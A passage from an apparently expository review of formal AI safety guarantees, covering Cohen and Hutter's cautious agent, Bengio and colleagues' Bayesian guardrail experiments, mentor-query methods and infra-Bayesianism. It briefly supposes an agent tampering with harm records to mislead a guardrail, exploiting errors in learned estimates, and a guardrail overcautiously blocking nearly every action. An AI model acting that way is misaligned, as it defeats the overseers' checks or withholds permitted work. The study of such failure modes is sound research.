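The theorem requires the designer to choose $\beta$ in advance. Suppose the true world has a prior probability of 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001. To keep the chance of causing $E$ below 5%, $1-\beta$ can be at most five in ten million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which could raise the true world's probability to nearly 1 and the limit to about five in 100,000. But letting the mentor act first does not change $c_E$, because the mentor's safe actions produce no evidence against the doomsday twin.

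The value of $c_E$ depends on the event, and a designer cannot calculate it for a danger nobody has thought of. If the prior halves a model's probability for every extra bit in its description, an event that takes 30 bits to describe has a $c_E$ of about one in a billion. Any fixed $\beta$ therefore protects against events that are simple enough but may fail for more complicated ones.

The theorem also does not distinguish between good and bad events. Curing a disease for the first time has a doomsday twin too. If $\beta$ is high enough to prevent an unknown catastrophe, it will also prevent beneficial events with a similar $c_E$, unless the mentor causes them first. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent is still likely to be useful, because people often miss patterns in their surroundings that their own observations would support with 99% confidence.

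The performance guarantee compares the agent and the mentor from the agent's current state. An agent that has already fallen into a trap can therefore match the mentor, because the mentor could do no better from there. Protection against traps comes entirely from the theorem on unprecedented events.

### Blocking actions that might do harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to a guardrail, a separate system that checks an agent's proposed actions and doesn't have to plan. The guardrail estimates the probability that an action will cause harm under each plausible theory of the world, and blocks the action if the highest estimate exceeds a limit.

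To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them by posterior probability, $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$, and keeps the theory in position $n$ if

$$p_n \ge \alpha\,(p_1 + \dots + p_n).$$

If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in this set forever. While it does, the highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm. In the 1% example, the guardrail keeps the trap theory and blocks b if $\alpha$ is 0.01 or less. For $\delta = 0.05$ and a true theory with a prior of 0.01, the guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.0005.

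Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that does not require choosing $\alpha$. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. With enough data, that theory's prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm. But the proof does not specify how much data is enough, and it assumes independent observations from a fixed source, which an agent that changes its behaviour does not produce.

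The experiment tested both guardrails on a bandit that can explode. Each of its ten arms had ten binary features, and an arm's average reward depended on which features a hidden list marked as valuable. A reward above a threshold made the bandit explode and ended the episode. The agent therefore had to avoid the highest rewards, much as a company might have to forgo profit to stay safe. Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

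With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate settings, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the predicted harm over the posterior, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The bound that does not use $\alpha$ was about as conservative as the lowest settings of $\alpha$.

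These results are discouraging for practical use of the theorem. With 1,024 equally probable hidden lists, a guarantee with $\delta = 0.05$ requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.00005, which is at the end of the range where the guardrail blocked nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues list preventing such overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help.

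Limiting the risk of each action also allows total risk to build up. With a limit of 0.1, the bandit exploded often even when the guardrail used the true probabilities, since 25 actions at that level of risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time. With a limit of 0.001, the chance of an explosion can still reach 63% after 1,000 actions. An agent that runs for years would need either an extremely low limit or one that falls over time.

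The evidence of harm may be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm occurs with one about when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the data don't favour either one. If the agent tampers with the records, the new data will favour the wrong theory. The guardrail can still block the first act of tampering if it has kept both theories and the correct one counts tampering as harm. As with an unprecedented event, the guardrail has to act before there is any evidence.

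### Trusting the advisor

Both designs that ask for help depend on what the advisor does rather than what the advisor approves. Cohen and Hutter regard this as safer than waiting for a supervisor to intervene, because a mentor may never take a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it.

Kosoy's condition is strict, however, because the advisor must never take a fatal action, even by accident. A surgeon with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal slip doesn't meet it. If every hypothesis correctly includes that chance, the fatal action passes the agent's safety test because the advisor might take it. The agent could then take it deliberately after sampling a hypothesis under which it looks best. An obvious repair would be for the test to require a minimum probability above zero, but the proof would have to allow for this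 change.

An agent also has to know when to ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general an agent that asks on a shrinking fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. This is because the mentor's policy may be too complicated for the agent to predict from past advice. They also show that asking this rarely is enough when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

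Their method doesn't require a posterior. It assumes that advice from one state is nearly as safe in similar states. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the assumption is

$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert.$$

With $L = 0.1$, following advice given in a state 0.05 away adds at most half a percentage point to the risk. The agent predicts what the mentor would do and asks for help unless the mentor has recommended that action in a sufficiently similar state. The assumption resembles the slope limit in LoSBO, but the agent does not need to know $L$, only to have a sensible measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly above 3 millimetres, a method that compared only sizes would wrongly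 treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as similar.

The 2025 paper extends this method to MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. Plaut and colleagues compare the total reward of the agent and the mentor when both start from the same state, so an agent that falls into a trap gets no credit for doing its best there. Both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

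where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Leaving out constants, a million steps would involve about 32,000 questions with one dimension, or 3% of steps. With ten dimensions, the figure is about 530,000, more than half of all steps. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the method would be of little use unless the agent could summarise the image in a few numbers that capture what matters for safety.

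This agent learns to do about as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre advisor. However, the guarantee for this agent does not require the mentor to be safe. If the mentor sometimes causes a catastrophe, the guarantee is only that the agent will cause one at most slightly more often than the mentor does.

### When the truth is not among the models

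The guarantees of Kosoy, of Cohen and Hutter, and of Bengio and colleagues all require the true world to be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter suggest including every world that a computer program could simulate, which would make this assumption almost harmless. But computing the posterior would then be hopeless, and they acknowledge that their agent is tractable only for very simple model classes. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to estimate the necessary probabilities. The agent might then find and exploit errors in those estimates, as planners do with errors in learned models.

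*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that a realistic agent can never include the true world among its models, because the world is more complex than the agent and contains the agent itself. An agent with low regret for every model in its class can still do badly in a world outside the class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of an agent that is prepared only for bandits. It takes a bad action until its observations stop alternating between 0 and 1, then takes the right action forever. No bandit is likely to produce a long alternating sequence, so the agent's regret is very low for every bandit. In a world that always alternates, which is easy to predict but isn't a bandit, it takes the bad action forever.

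*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, proposes a different kind of hypothesis to deal with this problem, one that can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For instance, it might specify every second bit in a sequence and allow the others to be anything. Formally, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by its worst expected result over the set, as in maxmin expected utility. The true world only has to be consistent with one of the hypotheses.

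*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the benefit with a bet. An opponent chooses one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. The agent wins \$1.10 for a correct answer and loses \$1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian agent that assumes the choice of question is unrelated to its own answers considers the bet favourable. But if the opponent can predict those answers and knows the correct ones, it will ask a question the agent gets wrong whenever there is one. There is at least one such question three times out of four, so the agent loses an average of \$0.475 per bet. An infra-Bayesian agent that makes no assumption about how the opponent chooses will refuse to bet.

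Researchers have proved results about learning with such hypotheses, mainly for bandits. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* gave the first efficient algorithm for a substantial class of these bandit problems. An adversary picks the true hypothesis from a known class, then in each round chooses any outcome distribution that the hypothesis allows. The average outcomes must satisfy unknown linear equations, and the reward is a known linear function of the agent's action and the outcome. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so there may be little room to extend the algorithm.

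Regret has a weaker meaning here than in an ordinary bandit, because the agent only has to match what the true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose the hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.2 from arm 2. If arm 2 actually yields 0.9 in every round, an agent that always pulls arm 1 and gets 0.5 has no regret by this measure.

This work addresses misspecification but not traps, which *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes as a separate open question that infra-Bayesianism does not try to solve. A simpler version of Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm shows why addressing misspecification can conflict with avoiding traps. It tracks which average outcomes seem possible, starting from a set that is too small, and picks the arm with the best worst case within that set. The agent is therefore pessimistic about what each hypothesis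 leaves open but optimistic about what it has not yet observed. If it cannot identify any possible outcome for some arm, it pulls that arm to find out. In a bandit, this causes at most a few poor rounds, but in a world with traps, it could permanently prevent the agent from doing anything useful.
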